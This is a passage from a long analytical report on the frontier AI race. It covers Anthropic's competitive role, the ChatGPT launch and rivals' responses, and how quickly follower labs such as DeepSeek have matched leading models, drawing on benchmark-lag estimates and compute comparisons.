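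Anthropic justifies staying ahead partly by saying that others would lead less responsibly. Zarkesh argues that this gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of other labs, because anyone who came to think better of OpenAI would find their own work harder to defend. Anthropic may therefore have made the labs more hostile to each other, in addition to bringing another lab into the race.

*AISN #86*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that Anthropic has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company by concentrating on coding ability. The centre also led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and has more than 1,000 signatories. They include the president of MIRI, several Nobel laureates and a co-founder of Musk's xAI, so they probably did not all sign for the same reasons.

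Anthropic replies that the frontier would advance without it, led by less careful firms. Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Anthropic's argument resembles the one Altman made to Musk in 2015, when Google held the position OpenAI holds now. But it doesn't require Anthropic to build AGI first, because the world may still benefit if Anthropic's example improves every lab's safeguards.

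Zvi argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one to build more capable AI and the other a "race to the top" on safety. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how safe "the top" is, and he thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place, so the race to the top is a poor reason for going first.

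Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race must also have varied over time. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Google's leaders did not take up a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and Meta's leaders were not interested in large language models either. Few companies were in the race then, so one more could have mattered a great deal. But Anthropic was keeping Claude to itself at the time, and its founders' largest contribution to the pace was probably their earlier work at OpenAI. Once ChatGPT had brought in many other companies, an extra competitor made less difference. A company at the very front has more effect, because its rivals have to catch up with it.

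### Anthropic at the front

By November 2026 Anthropic had one of the two leading public models. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and was three points behind it on another. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its shares began trading on 19 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), the non-profit evaluator Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That is uncomfortably close to the policy's threshold of doubled progress, although the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI.

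Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company is moving more than 100 people from building models to alignment, security and related work, on top of the dozens already moved. It has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before companies use a much more powerful model in this way. Investors did not react badly at first, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

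The delay could provide some of the evidence that the argument lacks. In Gan's model, rivals would only partly match such a slowdown. If OpenAI and Google delay their own training runs and cite Anthropic's decision as a reason, that would support the idea of a race to the top. If they keep to their schedules and use the time to overtake Anthropic, its fear about the weakest protections would look justified, and its example would appear to have had little influence. A general slowdown would be harder to interpret, because several leading companies, including Anthropic, have also signed a safety agreement with the US government.

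Internal records like the emails from Musk's lawsuit could show whether OpenAI or Google ever shortened its testing because of a Claude release, or adopted a safeguard because Anthropic had one. It would also help to know whether competitors drop a precaution when Anthropic does. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It expects to start training the postponed model around then, unless it decides its safeguards need more time.

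## What did the release of ChatGPT change?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic already had chatbots that they were keeping from the public. Within five months, Google had launched a competitor and merged its two AI laboratories to move faster, and Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its search engine. OpenAI's rivals already knew how to build such a system, but ChatGPT showed them how many people wanted one and how much they might lose by leaving the market to OpenAI.

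### Chatbots the public could not use

Google had unveiled LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021. In December 2022, some employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to Entrepreneur, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", though it wanted to get such models into real products. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke that month of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

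Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of its chatbot, Sparrow, in 2023, and was first working on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. He also urged competitors to be more careful, saying "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) dates this warning to a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, although it reads like a reply to ChatGPT because TIME published it in January 2023.

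These companies had different reasons for waiting. Anthropic kept Claude back because it feared starting a race, while Google's leaders talked mostly about embarrassment. Google also had a business to protect, since a chatbot that answered questions directly might reduce its income from search advertising, as Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* pointed out. If waiting came to threaten Google's reputation and revenue, the same concerns would become reasons to release a chatbot.

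### A rumour about Anthropic

Mallaby reports in his biography of Hassabis that OpenAI dropped its usual caution and rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar, according to the LessWrong review of the book.

A Reuters investigation, published in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), supports most of this. Four people familiar with the events said that some OpenAI staff had been working on a "super-assistant", and that co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. Managers had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November, Altman heard rumours about Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one of the four recalled.

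The two accounts agree on the haste and its cause but differ slightly on the rumour. Anthropic did have a chatbot, as the Reuters sources said OpenAI had heard, but it was not about to release it. The four sources are anonymous and were recalling events more than three years old, so the exact wording of the rumour is probably lost.

Other recollections suggest that OpenAI was less single-minded about the decision. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that executives spent an entire meeting weeks before the launch debating whether to release the tool, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. Some doubted it was worth their time. Willison (2025) quotes Brockman's remark to Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", and Altman's announcement called ChatGPT an "early demo" and "very much a research release". These accounts are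 compatible with the rumour, which could easily have persuaded people who were undecided. They also suggest that OpenAI did not foresee how large a race it was about to start.

If the March plan is a fair guide, the rumour brought the release forward by three or four months. The mistaken belief that Anthropic planned to launch its chatbot helped to start the race that Anthropic had hidden the chatbot to avoid. The missile race of the 1950s involved the same kind of error. Anthropic could have told OpenAI that it had no plans to launch, but after the split of 2020 Altman would have had little reason to believe it.

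### "We made them dance"

The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to ITIF (2023), a technology policy institute. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based its ChatGPT estimates on web traffic data, not OpenAI's own count, but Google responded before better figures were available.

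By 21 December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", and one executive called the response to chatbots make or break for the company (Hemmadi, 2022, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*). Pichai reportedly pulled several groups off other work. In January, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI.

The two companies then announced competing products a day apart. On Monday 6 February, Pichai (2023) introduced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Selected testers would get it first, and the public would follow "in the coming weeks". On Tuesday, Microsoft showed a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would come out and dance. "I want people to know that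 we made them dance," he said in an interview quoted by Bove (2023) in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*.

On Wednesday journalists noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, cutting its value by about $100 billion, according to *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023). This was the kind of embarrassment Dean had warned about two months earlier. Google still opened Bard to the public in March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic began releasing Claude. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, worried that companies were releasing such products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them.

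Microsoft had much to gain and little to lose from upsetting the search market, because Google held about 93% of it and Bing just over 3%. Google's leaders were reacting to a loss they expected but had not yet suffered. Before the end of the year Nadella called his own talk of challenging Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). By then Google had reorganised its research.

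### Wartime at DeepMind

About five months after ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. Pichai and Hassabis promised staff safer systems and said that combining the teams would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (*Google DeepMind*). In his own announcement, Hassabis wrote that the work demanded "greater speed" and simpler decision-making (Google DeepMind, 2023). The first joint project, a series of large models that handle images as well as text, became Gemini.

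TIME describes the merger as a reaction to ChatGPT, and Alba and Love (2023) call it Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis gives a different reason in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), saying that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects. Both explanations are plausible. The shortage would have forced a choice eventually, and ChatGPT is the more likely reason Google made it that April.

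Armstrong and his co-authors had recommended mergers as a way to make a race safer. This merger reduced Google's frontier teams from two to one, but its purpose was to compete harder with teams outside Google. Hassabis now says he is proud of "getting the shipping culture going". In February 2025 he also said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, as Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* reported. Concern about racing evidently does not stop a lab's leader from racing, at least when his company's main business is under threat.

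### The entrants of 2023

Several other developers joined the race that year or greatly enlarged their efforts.

| Company | Start | Money by the end of 2023 | Its leaders on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 2022; chatbot released May 2023 | About $1.5 billion | Mustafa Suleyman expected AI development to need a pause eventually |
| xAI | Incorporated March 2023, announced in July | About $135 million, out of $1 billion sought | Elon Musk considered AI a danger to civilization |
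| Mistral | April 2023 | About €490 million | Arthur Mensch opposed regulating the underlying models, and later said he did not believe in AGI |
| Meta | Existing company; released two generations of Llama models in 2023 | Its own profits | Chief AI scientist Yann LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover |

The founders of Inflection and xAI took the danger seriously but started new labs anyway. According to TIME, Inflection's Suleyman thought labs would have to pause before they got too far towards AGI, but not yet. He first wanted to reach what he called artificial capable intelligence, meaning systems that could serve as anyone's personal assistant, medical adviser and chief of staff. Because these systems would be commercially valuable and the pause would come only after them, his position was unlikely to slow any lab down for some time.

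Suleyman started Inflection with Reid Hoffman. Suleyman, Hoffman and Musk had all been at the 2015 SpaceX meeting, and between them they went on to found or fund OpenAI, Inflection and xAI.

Musk's reasons for starting xAI were partly political. Victor and McLaughlin reported in *OpenAI President on Musk Criticism* that he wanted an "anti-woke" alternative to ChatGPT. Brockman conceded that the critics had a point, because OpenAI had been slow to let users adjust the chatbot's behaviour. The founders of DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015 had imagined rivals who disagreed about safety or about who should control AGI. Once a chatbot had millions of users, the political views in its answers could also be a reason to build another one.

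Mistral and Meta were a more serious problem for the original hope because their leaders did not accept its premise. Even one unworried developer can limit how careful the others can be. Both companies published models for anyone to download. After Meta released Llama 2, one British expert compared publishing models this way to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb, according to The Guardian (2023). LeCun and Mensch saw open models as a defence against control by a few companies, much as Altman and Musk had in 2015.

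### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter said governments should step in if the labs could not agree to do so. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading developer announced a pause.

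That September, the institute's co-founder, MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but "were trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". He said no company could pause alone.

If Tegmark is right, the executives agreed about the danger and lacked only a way to act together, like the distrustful firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But he did not name the executives, and an executive loses nothing by expressing sympathy to a campaigner in private. Public statements, like those the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic made in January 2026, would have been better evidence.

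The letter's terms also put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and under the pause a developer with a weaker model could have kept training until it reached the same level. OpenAI would therefore have lost much of its lead, while a newcomer would have faced almost no restriction. Musk incorporated xAI in the same month he signed the letter. His fear of AI was long-standing and probably sincere, but people at OpenAI could not have been expected to overlook his interest in the outcome.

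Tegmark had not expected the companies to stop, and he considered the letter a success because it made alarm about AI respectable. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the letter, but all three signed the statement. Signing it meant recognising a danger but did not require them to give anything up.

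When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its directors spoke to Amodei about merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic under his leadership. Daily Sabah reports that they soon moved on to other ideas, and that news of the proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees. Altman returned to the company within days of his dismissal.

### What was already under way

The conditions for the race existed before ChatGPT. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in about $3 billion before the January 2023 deal. Suleyman and Hoffman founded Inflection months before ChatGPT came out. Pichai wrote in his Bard announcement that the computing power behind the largest AI systems was doubling every six months. OpenAI already planned to release GPT-4 in the spring, possibly with a chat assistant. Dean had said that Google wanted its language models in products.

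Without the rumour, the public would probably have had a capable chatbot by the middle of 2023 anyway. The "code red" in December and the hurried launch of Bard in February would have been much less likely without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's popularity mattered more than the haste of its release, because OpenAI would have revealed the same demand by releasing a chatbot after four more months of testing. The informal restraint of 2022 could have survived only if no developer had ever released a successful chatbot.

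DeepMind had also helped its competitors before the race became public. In early 2022 it published a paper on a model called Chinchilla. The paper showed that developers had been training many of the most advanced models inefficiently, and explained how to get more ability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use the method to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind went ahead, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". Hassabis added that open publishing might soon have to end, because some readers, including nation states, used the shared research but contributed nothing to it.

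## How did the ability to build frontier models spread, and how large is the lead now?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public AI models in late 2026. More than a dozen other developers build competitive models, and most estimates put the best of them between four and eight months behind. The leaders helped them catch up by publishing methods, losing staff and selling access to their models. Investors paid for new labs, and a given level of ability kept getting cheaper. Computing power, however, has remained concentrated among a few owners.

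### Published methods

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper was one of several that helped competitors, and the two most important came earlier. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all of today's language models. It relates every word in a passage to every other word, and because it processes them all at once, developers can train it efficiently on thousands of chips. In 2020 OpenAI published the scaling laws that Dario Amodei had helped to discover, which let developers predict from small, cheap experiments how much better a larger model would be. Together, the two papers gave newcomers a design to copy and a reason to think that spending more on it would produce a better model.

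Competitors can also learn from a leader that keeps its methods secret, because a working product shows that something is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but several labs had their own reasoning models within months, and some of them used several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

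Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. Large labs read small labs' papers too. A lab that copies a method must still do its own training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Some methods, including the transformer, also save more computing power at larger scales, so the largest labs gain most from them.

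### People who leave

When staff leave a lab, they take knowledge that papers omit, such as which experiments failed. The clearest example is Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. With that experience and enough money, they reached the frontier with Claude 3 in only a little over three years.

Researchers also move towards the richest labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Departing staff therefore explain the growth in American labs better than in Chinese ones such as Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University.

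### Money

Amodei told Perrigo that AI consists of simple components and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money." Recent entrants in China support his claim. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, having trained it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between developers. Xiaomi, which makes more than a hundred products, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter. Popularity there depends heavily on price, so it doesn't prove that either company had reached the frontier.

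The amount that counts as "enough" has risen quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, about a ninetyfold increase in its yearly rate of spending. Amodei's remark is still true, but far fewer organisations have enough money now than when he made it in 2024.

### Falling costs

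The price of using a model of a given ability, by contrast, has fallen, though estimates of how fast vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of reaching a given test score may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score. Another study it cites found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about threefold on AIME 2024, another set.

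*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a steep drop in the cost of using models for hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents.

These are the costs of running a model. Training one also gets cheaper for developers willing to arrive late. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek reached the same level with about a seventh of the computing power, though Epoch labels its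 GPT-5 figure speculative.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research behind it. Competitors can do this even if a leading lab keeps all its methods secret, because the lab earns its money by answering customers' questions.

Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models that had learned from it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, R1 scored 71.5%. A student with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold,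 but probably not tenfold.

How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" activities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese labs deny relying on the practice. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, when about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1. But distillation alone could not have taught a model to reason across many kinds of task, which usually also takes large-scale trial-and-error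 practice.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek combined several of these routes. It grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, so it didn't need to find investors. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning.

V3 is a transformer that uses a "mixture of experts", an older published technique in which only part of the network works on each token. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so training and running it takes much less computation than its size suggests. DeepSeek also added inventions of its own. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. In group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used to train R1, the model tries the same problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above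 the group's average. This removes the need for a second model to judge how good each attempt is.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its technical report. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into working around those slow connections.

The report also gives the famous cost of about $5.6 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only V3's final training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as the report states, as well as salaries and R1's additional training. These omissions matter because AI labs spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch AI. A competitor with $5.6 million could not have built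 V3 unless it already knew what DeepSeek had learned from its experiments.

R1 still probably took much less computation to train than OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The models were also good. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that V3 scored 94.1 on a combination of tests, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was seven months older. The first R1 was about 12 points behind o1 on a harder set, and an updated version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

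DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described how it had trained the model, so others could build on both. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a public project called Open-R1 to recreate the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Several other Chinese labs began to release open-weight models, including Baidu, which had previously insisted on keeping its models closed and named DeepSeek as a reason for the change. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. R1 may have mattered more as a demonstration, both to other Chinese labs and to investors, whose selling cut the market value of American technology companies by about $1 trillion.

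### From test scores to months

The lead is hard to measure because a test that separates the best models one year may be too easy the next, and developers seldom all report results on the same tests. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests in a single Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method. Each model has one unknown ability. Each test has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which reflects how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch fits all these values together to match the known results as closely as possible. This puts models on the same scale even if they have been given different tests.

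CAISI uses a simpler version of the same idea. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI rescales abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

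Epoch AI converted the gap from points to months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no model had been clearly better than it. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

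The average lag was four months under the 5% rule, which favors the open model, especially when that model's score is uncertain. The lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the leader's. The average gap on the index was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

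Other groups have used similar methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight Chinese model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent comparisons in narrower fields.

| Comparison | Measured by | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
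| Open-weight and closed models | AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese and US models | CAISI, May 2026 | General | About 8 |
| Chinese and US models | CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| Chinese and US models | scaling01, July 2026 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 |

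The two comparisons overlap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. They are not independent evidence for the same gap.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the follower is now. A lab deciding whether it can slow down needs to know how long its rivals will take to reach its present level. That time has to be forecast, and it can be much longer. scaling01 made both calculations for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. K3 matched the American frontier of about five months earlier. But on their overall trend, Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a likely range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The forecast assumes that recent trends continue, and it relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

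### First place and second place

The gap between the leader and its closest competitor is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, an OpenAI model had the top score on 5 February 2026, a Google model overtook it on 19 February, and another OpenAI model retook the lead on 5 March. Each time, the scores differed by about one point, far less than the uncertainty in any of them. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that since late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the period before. On this evidence, the leader is usually a few weeks ahead of second place, and it may not be ahead at all.

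But public releases can hide a longer lead. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February. That was about six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before the public could use a related model, Claude Fable 5. Rivals had unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies can tell who was ahead in those months.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the gap between the top two developers limits how careful the leader can be. A single American lab could therefore take only a few weeks for extra caution before a rival passed it. If the three leading American labs slowed down together, they might have several months before a Chinese or open-weight developer caught up.

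### Why followers may look closer than they are

Developers can train their models for popular public tests, and a developer that is behind has a strong reason to, since a good score is the quickest way to show that it has caught up. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, but in CAISI's tests it matched one that was eight months old. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another.

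In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. He may have been about right, judging by Kimi K3, which Moonshot released ten weeks later. K3 rivalled the best American models on key tests, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But 24 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published were about vision or acting as an agent, and none measured hacking. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind an OpenAI model seven months older. The British and American institutes tested K3's hacking skills together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found them significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

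There are also reasons to be wary of the larger estimates. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda, and points out that the gap is widening on CAISI's index but fairly constant on another. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes deliberate selection less likely. AISI also says it probably underrated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

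The newest figures differ more sharply. In October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models just 3% behind American ones, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, and Anthropic's model 83.4. This percentage can't be converted into a length of time, because gaining two or three points may take a few weeks or most of a year. It also comes from a single public test.

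By late November, Tom's Hardware reported a very different result on Artificial Analysis's broader index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. In July the original K3 had ranked third in the world on that index. The change came partly from new American models and partly from a new scoring method, on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. Tom's Hardware said the gap could grow from between three and six months to about nine, because Chinese labs are losing access to rented Nvidia chips and American labs have made distillation harder. This is a plausible guess rather than a measurement like Epoch's.

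### Who has the computing power

The strongest evidence that the frontier is still exclusive is the gap in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion and has the capacity of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That implies a capacity of about 1.2 million H100s for Colossus 2. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to about 141,000 by early 2028, still an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

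The gap in chip production is wider. AI chips need specialized fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia's lead in total computing power produced will shrink from about 200 times to about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

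Besides using Huawei's chips, Chinese companies have bought Nvidia chips, smuggled them and rented them in other Asian countries. But the US Department of Commerce has recently tightened its rules on renting, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases as a result. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

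Chinese models are only months behind, which is surprising given these figures. This is partly because the leaders use much of their computing power to discover what works and to serve their customers, and a follower can use less for both. The leaders may also soon gain a new advantage. As AI does more AI research, a lab with more chips and better models can run more artificial researchers. Epoch AI thought in April that this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

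### The newest level and last year's level

The evidence looks contradictory only if two different questions are confused. One is how many developers can reach the newest level. Gul counts three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, might bring the count to five, since in September both had models that ranked above Kimi K3. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI might have hoped for a number nearly as small, though they would have chosen a different set of companies.

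Once the leaders reach a given level, many other developers match it within a year, and often sooner. Gul names 15 Chinese organisations with their own model families, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Meituan, and says there are dozens. They vary in strength, but the best are within the lags measured above. People can also run capable models without developing their own. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

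The same distinction helps reconcile two findings about open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues found that each time a leading lab introduced a new kind of model, open models took about half as long as before to match the first example. They needed eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, and just under five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts consider the first reliable agent. Yet the average lag measured by Epoch grew slightly, from three months to four. Followers can reach a given level of capability faster than they used to without getting closer to the leaders, because the leaders are also advancing faster.

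Whether the spread or the lead matters more depends on what the main danger is. If it is that the first developer of AGI will be careless or misuse its power, only the few leading companies have to be trustworthy. But if a model becomes dangerous once it can, for example, help an amateur build a biological weapon, having only a few leading companies offers little lasting protection. Other developers are likely to reach the same capability within about a year of the leaders, and some of them will publish models that anyone can download.

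## Can a lab confine an ability by withholding the model?

Developers have repeatedly tried to keep capable models away from the public. These attempts have delayed the spread of the models' abilities by between a week and about two years, but have not prevented it. The delay depends mostly on how many other developers can build an equivalent model and whether the parameters stay on the original developer's machines.

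| Model | What the developer withheld | Time until others had an equivalent | Main use of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | The full model, its training code and its data | About six months, when students published a copy | Research on misuse and detection |
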